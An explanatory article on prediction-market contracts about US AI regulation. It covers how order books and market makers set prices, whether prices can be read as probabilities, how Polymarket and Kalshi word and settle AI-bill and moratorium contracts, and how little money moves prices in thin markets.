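# Reflexivity and Manipulation in Prediction Markets on AI Regulation

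## How event contracts turn trades into probabilities

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, known as event contracts. Someone who expects the US Federal Reserve to cut interest rates this year can buy a contract that pays $1 if the cut happens and nothing if it does not. The price lies between 1 and 99 cents, so readers have come to treat it as a probability, taking a price of 30 cents to mean a 30% chance of a cut. Elections made these markets famous and most trading is now on sport, but the exchanges also list contracts on AI policy, such as whether Congress will pass a particular bill.

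AI policy is an awkward subject for a prediction market because some of the people who can trade on a bill also write it, lobby over it or learn the outcome early. Whether the price can still serve as a forecast depends on how trading produces it.

### An order book and a 13-cent contract

An event contract might pay $1 to the buyer of Yes if Congress passes a certain AI bill by the end of the year, and to the buyer of No if it doesn't. Because exactly one of them will win, the exchange can create a Yes and a No together whenever two traders put up a dollar between them, say 13 cents from one and 87 cents from the other. The exchange holds the dollar until resolution, the ruling on whether events met the contract's terms, and then pays the winner.

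Traders find each other through the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price. A book for the AI bill might look like this:

| Standing offer | Equivalent offer | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Sell Yes at 15¢ | Buy No at 85¢ | 2,000 |
| Sell Yes at 13¢ | Buy No at 87¢ | 1,000 |
| Buy Yes at 11¢ | Sell No at 89¢ | 800 |
| Buy Yes at 10¢ | Sell No at 90¢ | 3,000 |

The spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers, 11 cents, and the lowest a seller accepts, 13 cents. A trader who wants to buy a Yes contract immediately pays 13 cents, while a more patient one can offer 12 cents and hope a seller accepts.

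Many of the standing offers come from market makers, which are traders or programs ready to both buy and sell. A market maker who buys Yes at 11 cents and sells it at 13 earns the spread, but leaving those offers open is risky. If the chair of the key committee endorses the bill, whoever sees the news first can buy at 13 cents before the market maker withdraws the offer. *Prediction markets* (Gerlacher and Cohen, 2026), a guide to the industry for lawmakers, lists large trading firms such as Susquehanna and Jump Trading as market makers. Kalshi, the largest federally regulated exchange for event contracts, also has an in-house market-making team.

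Now suppose a trader has followed the bill closely and puts its chance at 20%. She gains 87 cents per contract if it passes and loses 13 cents if it fails, so her expected profit is

0.20 × 87¢ − 0.80 × 13¢ = 17.4¢ − 10.4¢ = 7¢

which is simply the gap between her 20% and the price of 13. For 1,000 contracts she pays $130 and expects to make $70 on average, although by her own reckoning she will lose the whole $130 four times out of five. Fees take a little of this. On Kalshi's gasoline-price contracts, Gerlacher and Cohen report, traders who accept a standing offer pay between 7 cents and $1.75 per 100 contracts, which would come to at most $17.50 here. She need not wait for the vote, either: if a friendly hearing lifts the price to 18 cents, she can sell and keep 5 cents a contract before fees.

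The $70 depends on her own estimate. If the true chance is 10%, she loses an average of 3 cents per contract to the people who sold to her.

Her purchase also uses up the 1,000 contracts on offer at 13 cents, and the next cheapest offer is 15 cents. That is still cheap to anyone who thinks the chance is 20%. Buying can keep pushing the price up until the people who think it is too high want to sell as many contracts as others want to buy. The implied probability is that price read as a percentage chance.

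### When the price equals the average belief

Why should that balance point say anything about the bill? Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, gave the standard answer. In their main model each trader has wealth y and a belief q about the chance of the event, and is too small to move the price p. Traders have "log utility," meaning that a given percentage gain in wealth is worth the same to them however rich they are. This makes them cautious: they bet more the further the price is from their belief, but they hold something back unless they are certain. Each of them buys

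x = y (q − p) / (p (1 − p))

contracts, where a negative number means buying No.

With $1,000, the trader who believes 20% would buy about 619 Yes contracts at 13 cents each, spending about $80. A skeptic with $1,000 who puts the chance at 6% would want about 619 No contracts at the corresponding price of 87 cents. Their orders match, so the market clears with Yes at 13 cents, the average of their two estimates. The price equals the average estimate for any number of such traders, provided that wealth is unrelated to opinion.

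If traders' wealth and opinions are correlated, the price becomes an average of their opinions weighted by wealth. Giving the skeptic $3,000 lowers the price to 9.5 cents, while giving it to the believer instead raises the price to 16.5 cents, though nobody has changed their mind. Wolfers and Zitzewitz see a possible merit in this weighting, since people who forecast well may end up with more money to bet. But it also lets a few traders have a large influence on the price. Gerlacher and Cohen cite an analysis of Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, in which 2% of traders accounted for 90% of the volume.

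Log utility is mainly a mathematical convenience, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other attitudes to risk. With beliefs spread evenly over a 10-point range, the price typically stayed within a percentage point of the average belief. The gap widened as beliefs spread out and was largest for prices near $0 and $1. They also compared market prices with real opinions from a free contest, in which about 1,300 players per game stated the probability that a football team would win. Across 1.4 million answers, prices were close to the average opinion, though somewhat too low for underdogs and too high for favorites.

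The average belief approximates the actual chance only if traders hold real information and their errors roughly cancel. If a thousand people have all read the same mistaken article about a bill, they will share its error, and averaging their beliefs will not remove it.

### Manski's objection

Wolfers and Zitzewitz were replying to Charles Manski, an economist who had complained that researchers spoke of "market probabilities" without any formal argument for them. Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004) models traders who care only about expected profit and spend their whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. With $100, a trader can buy 769 Yes contracts at 13 cents each but only 115 No contracts at 87 cents. For the numbers of Yes and No contracts to match, there must be nearly seven No buyers for every Yes buyer, so Yes buyers make up 13% of all traders.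 In this model, a price of 13 cents means that 13% of traders put the chance above 13%.

The average belief could be well above or below the 13-cent price. If 87% of traders think the bill has no chance and the rest put its chance just above 13%, the average is about 1.7%. If 87% put the chance just below 13% and the rest are certain the bill will pass, the average is about 24.3%. In general, at a price of p, the average lies between p² and 2p − p². The price alone can't narrow that range or reveal whether traders nearly agree or disagree widely.

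Those results assume that traders' budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. If the two are related, or if traders differ in their risk preferences, the price depends on budgets and risk preferences as well as beliefs. Manski suggested that it might be better to ask informed people directly for their probabilities and reward them for accuracy.

The two papers disagree about how much a trader stakes. Manski thought his assumptions might be a best case for reading beliefs from prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call them a worst case, because traders in their own model choose how much to risk and because observed opinions and prices do not fit Manski's model. They seem right, since few people would bet everything they have on a bill passing because they think it has a 14% chance and the contract costs 13 cents.

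They warn, however, that forecasts may suffer when prices are near $0 or $1, when opinions vary widely, or when something constrains trading. A 5-cent contract on an obscure bill could easily meet all three conditions. An error of two points matters little at 50 cents but is nearly half the price at 5 cents. A study of more than 300,000 contracts, summarized in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026), found that cheap contracts on Kalshi won less often than their prices implied.

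### The exchanges and what people trade on them

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of event contracts, approved Kalshi in 2020. Polymarket started as a cryptocurrency site. It paid the CFTC a $1.4 million penalty in 2022 for running an unregistered market, and in 2025 agreed to buy a licensed exchange for $112 million. It now has a US exchange that the CFTC supervises and an international one that it doesn't, which Americans can reach by disguising their location.

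On a third site, Manifold, people trade play money on questions that users write. Using play money instead of cash may matter less than one would expect, at least for football. Wolfers and Zitzewitz entered the prices from a real-money exchange and a play-money exchange as separate contestants in a 2003 football forecasting contest, and the two entries finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000.

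Trading on the real-money exchanges has grown very fast. Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026), citing the data site DeFi Rate, reports that Kalshi handled $98.15 billion in October 2026 and Polymarket's US exchange $14.77 billion. In September 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket's international exchange together handled less than $5 billion, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*. Much of the growth comes from sport. *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) found that sport was also the main reason combined volume rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July.

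These totals greatly overstate the money at risk, because the usual method counts each contract at the $1 it might pay. A trader who spends $130 on 1,000 contracts adds $1,000 to the volume. Parlays, which pay only if several predictions all prove correct, inflate the totals most. Tupikova (2026) reported in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* that long-shot parlays made up 38% of Kalshi's $3.01 billion volume on one Saturday in September, on stakes of $4.1 million, or less than half a cent per dollar of parlay volume. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*, attributed about $68 billion of Kalshi's $142 billion third-quarter volume to parlays.

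Sports and combination contracts together made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, 2026, while finance and economics made up less than 1%, according to *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026). Pew Research Center found that politics made up 32% of Polymarket's international volume between July 2024 and spring 2026, and sport 39%, while politics made up only 4% of Kalshi's. Even national elections draw little trading compared with sports. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) puts trading on the midterms at $2.7 billion across both companies, which is less than Kalshi's volume on that one Saturday.

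Money bet on football parlays doesn't correct a mispriced contract on legislation, so a record month for the industry is weak evidence that a contract on an AI bill is liquid, meaning that people can trade a lot of it without moving the price much.

### What the probability reading takes for granted

Applied to the bill, the model of Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumes that traders have no influence over whether it passes and that its passage affects their wealth only through the contract. Relaxing the second assumption alone can shift the price. An AI company that would lose millions under the bill might pay 16 cents for a Yes contract it thinks is worth 13, because the payout would arrive just when the company needs it. The company is buying ordinary insurance, and traders without that exposure can correct the price by selling to it.

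The harder assumption to defend is that traders neither affect the event nor gain from the price itself. Legislators, their staff, lobbyists and AI companies can all change a bill's fate, and some of them would benefit if it merely looked doomed or inevitable. Macey and Enriques, who are law professors, separate trading on better information from trading to move a price and from interfering with an event or its settlement. Adding feedback from the price to the event gives five distortions:

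- Reflexivity is feedback in which a published price changes the chance of the event it forecasts. If supporters of an AI bill see it at 13 cents and give up on it for that reason, it becomes less likely to pass.
- Price manipulation is trading meant to shift the price rather than to profit from a better forecast. An opponent of the bill might sell Yes contracts at a loss so that news reports describe it as dead.
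- Outcome manipulation is acting to change the event itself so that one's contracts pay. A senator who holds No contracts and blocks the bill in order to collect on them is doing this.
- Settlement manipulation is altering the source or reading that decides a contract, without changing the wider event. Someone might plant a false entry in the legislative tracker named in the contract, so that it shows a vote that never took place.
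- Insider trading is trading on confidential information in breach of a duty or rule, as when a committee aide learns in confidence that the chair will drop the bill and buys No before the announcement. "Informed trading" is the wider term, and it includes lawful research such as an analyst's own count of likely votes.

One person can do more than one of these at once. The senator who blocks the bill knows before almost anyone else that it will fail, so buying more No contracts because of that knowledge could also be insider trading if a duty or rule forbids it.

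## What contracts on AI policy ask and how they are settled

Even if nobody manipulates it, the price of a contract on AI regulation can be a poor guide to whether Congress will regulate AI. The contract pays if someone rules that events have met its written terms, so the price is a forecast of that ruling. Those terms may be much broader or narrower than the contract's title.

### Four ways to pass an "AI safety bill"

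The 13-cent contract in the earlier examples has a real counterpart, Polymarket's "U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?" The title suggests a landmark law. The terms, which appear in Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, a record of the contract's trading, require much less. The contract pays if the president signs a bill by December 31, 2026 that does at least one of the following:

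- forbids the creation or release of specific AI systems
- limits how developers train AI systems, for example by capping the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model)
- keeps AI systems out of certain applications, such as dealing with customers or taking actions on the web
- requires AI systems to include mechanisms for human oversight or involvement

A bill can count without being mainly about AI or safety. If Congress passed a defense bill with one clause that kept AI out of a single kind of decision, Yes holders would have a good claim to the $1 payout. But a serious safety law might not count. According to MEXC's *Polymarket traders bet 13% on US AI safety bill by 2027*, Illinois lawmakers passed a bill in May 2026 that makes AI developers create risk plans. A federal law that required only risk plans would not clearly match any of the four provisions.

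Kalshi's contract, "Will AI regulation become law in 2026?", also pays on any one of four provisions, three of which resemble Polymarket's first three. But its official terms, *AILEGISLATION*, cover only products that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Where Polymarket's fourth provision is human oversight, Kalshi's is restrictions on Americans' use of foreign language models or on sales of American ones abroad. A law requiring human review of facial-recognition matches could therefore trigger a payout on Polymarket but not on Kalshi, while an export ban on language models could trigger one only on Kalshi.

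Kalshi's document is also unclear about whether a bill must become law to count. One sentence counts an "introduced bill" that newly places AI software under existing export bans, although the rest of the document counts only bills that have become law. Kalshi presumably means a bill that Congress later enacts.

The Senate bills of autumn 2026 would fare differently under Polymarket's and Kalshi's terms. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes John Kennedy's bill to require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism, Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and Josh Hawley's bipartisan bill on national security, civil liberties and labor protections. The Sanders ban fits Polymarket's first provision, and Kalshi's too if the banned systems use language models. Kennedy's shutdown mechanism looks like a form of human oversight,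 so Polymarket's contract would probably pay, but nothing on Kalshi's list matches it. Whether Hawley's bill meets either set of terms would depend on its individual clauses.

Neither exchange appears to list a contract on any of the three by name, so the general contracts are the closest thing to a price on them. None of the three looked likely to pass soon. Kennedy thought his own idea was the only feasible one in the near term, but he told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after.

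### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act counted

Polymarket ran a contract with the same terms for 2025, and Congress did pass a law that year aimed partly at AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. The Act arguably keeps AI systems out of "certain applications," since it targets a notorious use of image generators. But it punishes people for publishing an image, however it was made, and places no limits on the AI system itself.

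Traders expected the second interpretation to win. The contract kept trading long after the Act became law, and Struct shows that No sold for 99.9 cents in the final trades. Orrery's archived listing, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*, records the result as No.

Careful drafting can remove some of this doubt. In a background note to *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, a question for forecasters rather than traders, the RAND Forecasting Initiative explained that the Act concerned the publication of AI-generated content and did not directly regulate AI systems. A law counted only if it explicitly mentioned AI and created binding requirements aimed at it. Executive orders, research funding and general technology laws did not qualify. The question also resolved No, with a final forecast of 1%.

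The 2025 ruling doesn't bind whoever settles the 2026 contract, and another narrow law could go the other way. Suppose that a broad AI law would certainly count, and that the only other route to Yes is a narrow law restricting one use of AI. Ignoring traders' attitudes to risk, the price should then be

chance of a broad law + (chance of only a narrow law × chance that it counts)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that Congress passes only a narrow law. If such a law has a 50% chance of counting toward a Yes resolution, a price of 13 cents implies a 3% chance of a broad law, because 3% + 20% × 0.5 = 13%. If a narrow law has a 10% chance of counting, the same price implies an 11% chance of a broad law, because 11% + 20% × 0.1 = 13%. Someone asking whether Congress will regulate AI mostly wants to know the chance of a broad law, but cannot work out from the price whether it is 3% or 11%.

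### The 93% moratorium

By about June 2026, Polymarket's contract on an "AI data center moratorium" before 2027 had reached roughly 93%. The terms in Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* cover a bill that suspends approvals for new AI data centers "anywhere in the United States," so the contract can resolve Yes without any action by Congress. The article that MEXC carried nonetheless compared the 93% with the 13% for a safety bill and concluded that traders expected Washington to act far more readily on energy and infrastructure than on safety. It also gave the safety bill's deadline as the end of 2027, a year too late.

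Local governments were already passing such measures. According to a note on the contract's page, Polymarket's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*, 54 local bans have been enacted across 20 states, although the note attributes the price mainly to a federal bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March. The town board of Lysander, New York, approved a six-month pause on May 7, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. S&P Global describes an 18-month pause in Montgomery County, Maryland, as one of dozens of local measures.

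The contract's price had been only 25.5% in mid-March, according to PolyPulse's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*. In April, Maine's legislature voted to stop approvals for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026). The contract requires a bill to become law, so a vote of the legislature isn't enough.

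The contract's wording doesn't settle whether a town board's vote counts as passing a bill into law. If it does, the terms had already been met and Yes should have cost almost a dollar. If it doesn't, traders were still waiting for a state or Congress to act. Local boards usually pass resolutions or ordinances instead of "bills," and the contract's primary source is official information from the US government, which has little reason to record votes in Lysander.

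The price could depend heavily on how traders read that one word. As a rough calculation, suppose they saw a 50% chance that a state or Congress would enact a moratorium in time. A price of 92.5 cents would then imply an 85% chance that local measures count, since 85% + 15% × 0.5 = 92.5%.

*Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026) reports that the governor of Texas announced a statewide moratorium on data center approvals in September 2026, then lifted it in November after losing his election. No legislature passed a bill, so under the same wording the Texas moratorium should not count, even though a six-month pause in one New York town might.

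### Executive orders and federal preemption

Presidential action is simpler to judge, since one signature can decide the outcome. Kalshi's *Will Trump take down or change Biden’s AI order* (2024) opened four days after the 2024 election and paid if Trump repealed or modified President Biden's executive order on AI before May 1, 2025. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, and the contract settled Yes. It would have paid the same for a one-line amendment, so even this contract's price reflected the combined chance of a full repeal or a minor edit.

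Kalshi's *PRESACTION*, a template for contracts on presidential action, is stricter. The president must personally sign the type of document the contract specifies, and the document must deal with the topic in substance and have legal or policy effect. A contract on an executive order requiring government review of new AI models would pay nothing if the commerce secretary imposed the review, or if the president did so by memorandum.

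Manifold users have asked about preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state AI laws. The question *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* concerned a House provision that would have banned state and local AI regulation for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz then rewrote the provision as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, and a trader asked whether the current version would still count. The Senate dropped the provision, so the question would have resolved No either way.

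The creator of a later Manifold question, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, was more explicit. A law counts if it penalizes states for regulating AI, or if it overrides only some kinds of state AI rules. An executive order doesn't count, and neither does a federal law that overrides conflicting state laws only by implication. Even the narrow preemption clause in a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would be enough for Yes, so the price doesn't measure the chance of a sweeping ban on state regulation.

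The forecasting site Metaculus counts an executive order as well as a law in its question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which stood at 21% with 820 forecasters in mid-2026. Its forecast can therefore be well above Polymarket's price even if forecasters and traders agree on how likely Congress is to pass a law.

The table lists the market contracts, with prices from different dates. Its sources include ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, which tracks contract terms and prices, and *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a listing of the Kalshi contract by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare.

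| Contract | Pays on | Price or result | Volume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: AI safety bill in 2025 | Any one of four provisions | No | $110,000 | Struct |
| Polymarket: AI safety bill before 2027 | The same four | 9% on June 3, 2026 | $99,000 | ClearMarket |
| Kalshi: AI regulation in 2026 | Any one of four limits on language-model products | 32% (undated) | Not given | Solflare |
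| Polymarket: data center moratorium before 2027 | A bill anywhere in the US | 93% around June 2026 | $50,000 | Polymarket |
| Kalshi: Biden's AI order | Repeal or any modification | Yes | $38,000 | Kalshi |
| Manifold: preemption by July 14, 2025 | One House provision | No | 120,000 in play money | Manifold |
| Manifold: preemption by January 3, 2027 | Any explicit preemption of state AI rules | 24% (undated) | 2,300 in play money | Manifold |

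The four dollar figures add up to about $300,000. By comparison, traders had put more than $2.4 million by early January 2026 into Polymarket's contract on whether the US would acquire Greenland, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uncertain Bets on Greenland, Venezuela Test Prediction Markets* (2026).

### Who decides, and how

On Manifold, a question's creator normally decides the answer. The creator of the 2027 preemption question expected edge cases and promised to try to answer comments about them. Letting creators decide works well if they are conscientious, and traders lose only play money if a creator makes a mistake.

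Kalshi settles its own contracts. Under its terms for AI legislation, a contract expires at 10 a.m. Eastern time after a qualifying bill becomes law, or after the deadline if none does. Kalshi then checks the Library of Congress's record, ignoring any revisions made after expiration. Payment follows by the next day unless Kalshi opens a review of the outcome, which it may do "at its sole discretion."

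Kalshi's newer template for contracts on legislation, *LAW*, specifies several points that the AI terms leave open. A bill counts whether it becomes law by signature, through executive inaction or over a veto, even if a court challenge is pending. Polymarket's AI safety contract, by contrast, requires a bill "signed into federal law," which read literally would exclude one that Congress passed over the president's veto. The Kalshi template also ranks its sources, from the legislature down to newspapers and television networks, and lets Kalshi determine the payouts if it cannot establish the result.

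Kalshi used that kind of discretion to settle bets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. She appeared on stage but did not clearly sing, and Kalshi paid neither side in full. Figures in Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* imply that each No contract received 74 cents, whatever its holder had paid. One trader who had backed Yes complained to the CFTC and sought about $3,700. The agency distanced itself from the dispute, stressing that exchanges operate under their own rulebooks.

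Polymarket hands the decision to outsiders through a system called UMA, which usually works like this:

1. Someone on an approved list proposes an answer and puts up a bond.
2. Anyone who disagrees has a short period, typically two hours, to dispute the answer by putting up a matching bond. If nobody does, the answer stands and the contract pays.
3. After a first dispute, the process starts again with a new proposal. A second dispute sends the question to a vote.
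4. Holders of UMA's cryptocurrency token vote, with more votes for those who commit more tokens. They submit their votes in secret and reveal them afterward, so that nobody can simply copy the leading side.
5. The contract pays according to the winning answer. UMA rewards voters who sided with the majority and penalizes those who didn't.

The penalties discourage careless voting, but they also encourage voters to guess how others will vote, which may differ from the best reading of the terms. A token holder can also have money on the disputed contract. Bloomberg's *Polymarket is struggling with a $59 million bet about itself* (2025) describes the system as controversial among traders, some of whom had lost money on whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. The $59 million bet was on whether Polymarket would launch its own US platform by the end of 2025, which also proved hard to settle.

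### A disputed vote and an edited map

In March 2025, traders had put about $7 million into a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. The two governments had not reached a deal, but when the question went to a vote, the token holders chose Yes. One large holder cast about five million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own clarification of the terms but refused refunds, saying this was not a market failure. The two countries signed a deal on April 30, after the contract's deadline.

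Critics accused the large holder of voting to protect a bet, which would be settlement manipulation, but this remains an allegation. People who correctly forecast no deal by the deadline lost their money. Anyone pricing such a contract therefore has to forecast how the voters will settle it as well as whether the event will happen.

The other case involved the source that voters and proposers rely on. The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, publishes an online map of the front line in Ukraine, and Polymarket used it to settle contracts on Russian advances. One contract depended on whether Russian forces would take the town of Myrnohrad by November 15, 2025, judged by how the map shaded a particular intersection. That night someone edited the map to show a Russian advance there. The contract settled Yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called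 the edit unauthorized but did not say that it was made to win a bet. If it was, this was a clear case of settlement manipulation, since nothing had changed on the battlefield.

A false entry on Congress.gov would be more likely to be caught, because lawmakers, lobbyists and reporters would know that no such law existed. Disputes over contracts on AI bills are more likely to concern what a real law does. ClearMarket lists no committed source for Polymarket's AI safety contract, whose terms name official government information but also allow "a consensus of credible reporting." If Congress passed a narrow restriction on chatbots and the press called it America's first AI safety law, holders of Yes could cite the coverage as evidence that they had won.

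## What it costs to move a price in a thin market

Clear wording doesn't help much if hardly anyone trades the contract. The displayed price comes from the offers open at the time, and in a thin market a few hundred dollars can use up most of them.

### What a $500 order does

Suppose the best offers on the AI bill are the same as before, 11 cents to buy Yes and 13 cents to sell it, but with more sellers listed further up the order book:

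| Sell Yes at | Contracts | Cost of buying them all | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13¢ | 1,000 | $130 | $130 |
| 15¢ | 2,000 | $300 | $430 |
| 20¢ | 1,000 | $200 | $630 |
| 30¢ | 500 | $150 | $780 |

A trader with $500 to spend on Yes buys every contract offered at 13 and 15 cents, then uses her last $70 to buy 350 contracts at 20 cents. She now holds 3,350 contracts, bought at an average of 14.9 cents.

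The displayed price depends on the site. Kalshi shows the price of the last trade, so if that was 13 cents before her order, it is now 20. A site that shows the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell would go from 12% to 15.5%, because the best offer to buy is still 11 cents and the cheapest Yes contract left costs 20.

Depth is the number of contracts on offer at and near the best price. Price impact is how far the price moves per dollar of one-sided trading. Measured by the last trade, it is 1.4 cents per $100 here. The spread has grown from 2 cents to 9 and will stay there until someone posts new offers.

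If the bill's true chance is 12%, the contracts she bought for $500 are worth $402 on average, so moving the price cost her $98. Anyone else who puts the chance at 12% can profit by offering Yes at 19 cents. Enough such offers would bring the price back down, but in a thin market there may be nobody watching who wants to make them.

Some order books are deeper than the quantity at the best price suggests. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reproduces a Kalshi book from May 2025 for a contract on consumer price inflation. It had only $33.60 of Yes contracts at the best price of 32 cents but another $3,336 at 33 cents, so a $500 order would have moved the price by one cent. On Polymarket, according to *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026), the best price in a typical market accounts for 13.6% of the contracts on offer at the ten best price levels, compared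 with 10% if they were evenly split. Most of the depth is therefore behind the best price, and the spread doesn't show it.

### Paying a program to take the other side

An exchange can also guarantee some depth by paying for it. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. Under Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, the program keeps track of how many Yes contracts (y) and No contracts (n) traders hold, and computes

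C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Each trade costs the amount by which it raises C. The price of Yes is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

which always lies between 0 and 1 and rises as people buy Yes. Combining the two formulas gives C = n − b ln(1 − p). A purchase of Yes leaves n unchanged, so moving the price from p to p′ costs

b ln((1 − p) / (1 − p′))

The number b sets the market's depth. With b = $1,000, moving Yes from 13% to 30% costs 1,000 × ln(0.87/0.70), or about $217. The buyer receives 1,054 contracts. If the true chance is still 13%, the contracts are worth $137, so the expected loss is about $80.

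Pushing the price back from 30% to 13% takes the same number of No contracts, but those are more expensive, so it costs about $836. The $500 order from the earlier example would raise the Yes price from 13% to 47%. With b = $10,000, the same order would raise it to only 17%.

Someone has to fund the program's losses, which can reach at most b ln 2 if the market opens at 50%. That is $693 for b = $1,000 and $6,931 for b = $10,000. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes b as a subsidy, since more depth costs more but the cost never exceeds a known maximum. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and switched to an order book, which needs no subsidy once there are enough traders.

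An obscure contract on AI policy may never attract enough traders, and human and corporate market makers can leave. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that they can revise or cancel their offers in an order book when news arrives. The displayed price can therefore drop several points without a trade. Hanson's program, by contrast, keeps quoting prices.

### The fall of May 2026

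On the morning of May 18, 2026, Polymarket's AI safety contract was priced at 30 cents, up from 27 cents a week earlier. Nobody had traded it in the previous 24 hours. Orrery counted only $1,900 in standing offers, despite a healthy-looking spread of 1 cent.

By May 30 the price was 13 cents, as Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*, reported. ClearMarket recorded 9% on June 3. The total volume hardly changed:

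| Time in 2026 | Yes price | Total volume |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | 28¢ | $98,173 |
| Mid-May, slightly later | 30¢ | $98,190 |
| May 30 | 13¢ | About $99,000 |
| June 3 | 9¢ | $99,437 |

The mid-May figures come from two copies of Polymarket's page for the contract. Between the first copy and the second, the price rose two points while the total volume grew by $17. The price then fell 17 points on roughly $800 of trading, and 21 points on $1,247. The money involved may have been less than these figures, because Polymarket's totals count both sides of a trade, as the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) reports.

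Orrery's undated alert *The market moved* appears to cover one day of the fall. It shows the price dropping seven points to 23 cents in 24 hours, on $151.51 of trading.

By Hanson's formula, if traders had spent the whole $1,247 on No contracts, the market would have been about as deep as an automated one with b = $1,000. A sponsor could provide that much depth for at most about $700.

The approaching deadline explains little of the fall. If a qualifying bill was equally likely to become law on any remaining day, a 30% chance on May 18 would have fallen only to about 28.7% by May 30. Orrery suggested that traders might have been reacting to new information, but offered no example. The latest federal development in Miller's article is a White House policy framework from March. Illinois passed its AI bill on May 29, but a state law can't settle this contract.

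Trade data only slightly narrow the possible explanations for the price fall. Struct counted 1,678 transactions by 597 traders when total volume was $96,465, an average of $57 per transaction. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can look up which accounts sold as the price fell, but the record doesn't include the owners' names or reasons. The seller could have been a well-informed trader, someone who wanted the cash, or someone trying to make the bill look doomed. A market maker could also have lowered its offers.

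The fall isn't evidence of manipulation, or good evidence that the bill's prospects had worsened. The 30% may have been an error that nobody bothered to correct. The figures do show how little money the price was based on. Miller took 13 cents to reflect "a consensus" that significant federal regulation was unlikely soon, but an article written twelve days earlier could have given the chance as 30% on much the same volume.

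### Gaps that nobody closes

A very wide spread at least makes the problem visible. Suppose a contract on AI chip exports has a best offer to buy at 16 cents and a best offer to sell at 86 cents. The midpoint is 51 cents, which looks like an even chance, but traders who put the chance at 20% or at 80% have no reason to accept either offer. The last traded price would become 86 cents if someone bought a single contract, or 16 cents if someone sold one. Bürgi and colleagues left out any contract whose final spread was wider than 20 cents, and a newspaper quoting these prices would be wise to do the same.

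Prices can also differ between exchanges. On June 3, when Polymarket's AI safety contract stood at 9%, Kalshi's contract on AI regulation stood at 17%, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*. Kalshi's contract was even thinner, with $31 traded in the previous 24 hours and about $7,100 in all.

If the two contracts were on the same question, a trader could buy Yes on Polymarket for 9 cents and No on Kalshi for 83 cents. One of them would pay $1, for a profit of 8 cents on the 92 cents she spent. Fees and the cost of tying up her money for seven months could take about half of that. The book might hold only a few hundred contracts at those prices, so the remaining profit might not pay for an hour of her time.

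The different terms also make the trade risky. If Congress passed only an export ban on language models, which counts only on Kalshi, she would lose both bets. If traders on the two exchanges agreed completely, an 8-point gap would mean that a law counting only on Kalshi was 8 percentage points more likely than one counting only on Polymarket. That is possible, but with $31 traded a day, neglect explains the gap just as well.

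### Why low prices run high

Waiting has a cost, and it props up the price of unlikely events. Suppose everyone knows that a bill can't pass, seven months remain before the deadline, and cash in a savings account earns 5% a year. If Yes costs 2 cents, a trader can bet against the bill by buying No for 98 cents and collecting $1 at the end. She gains 2%, while the savings account would have paid 2.9%. Buying No beats the account only if it costs less than

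$1 / (1 + 0.05 × 7/12) = 97.2¢

so the Yes price of an impossible event can stay close to 3 cents.

The same cost makes prices less precise for events that might happen. A trader who puts the chance at 13% would buy Yes only below about 12.6 cents and bet against the event only if Yes traded above about 15.5 cents. Most of the range where the trader would do neither lies above 13 cents, because betting against an unlikely event ties up far more cash than betting on it.

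Exchanges can shrink this effect by paying interest. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to customers whose balance averages at least $250. With that interest, the impossible event could stay at just under 1 cent if cash earns 5% elsewhere. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on 13 listed events, such as the 2028 presidential election and a ceasefire in Ukraine. The AI safety contract isn't one of them, so if cash earns the same 5% elsewhere, its price of 9 cents on June 3 could have persisted even with every trader putting the chance at about 6%.

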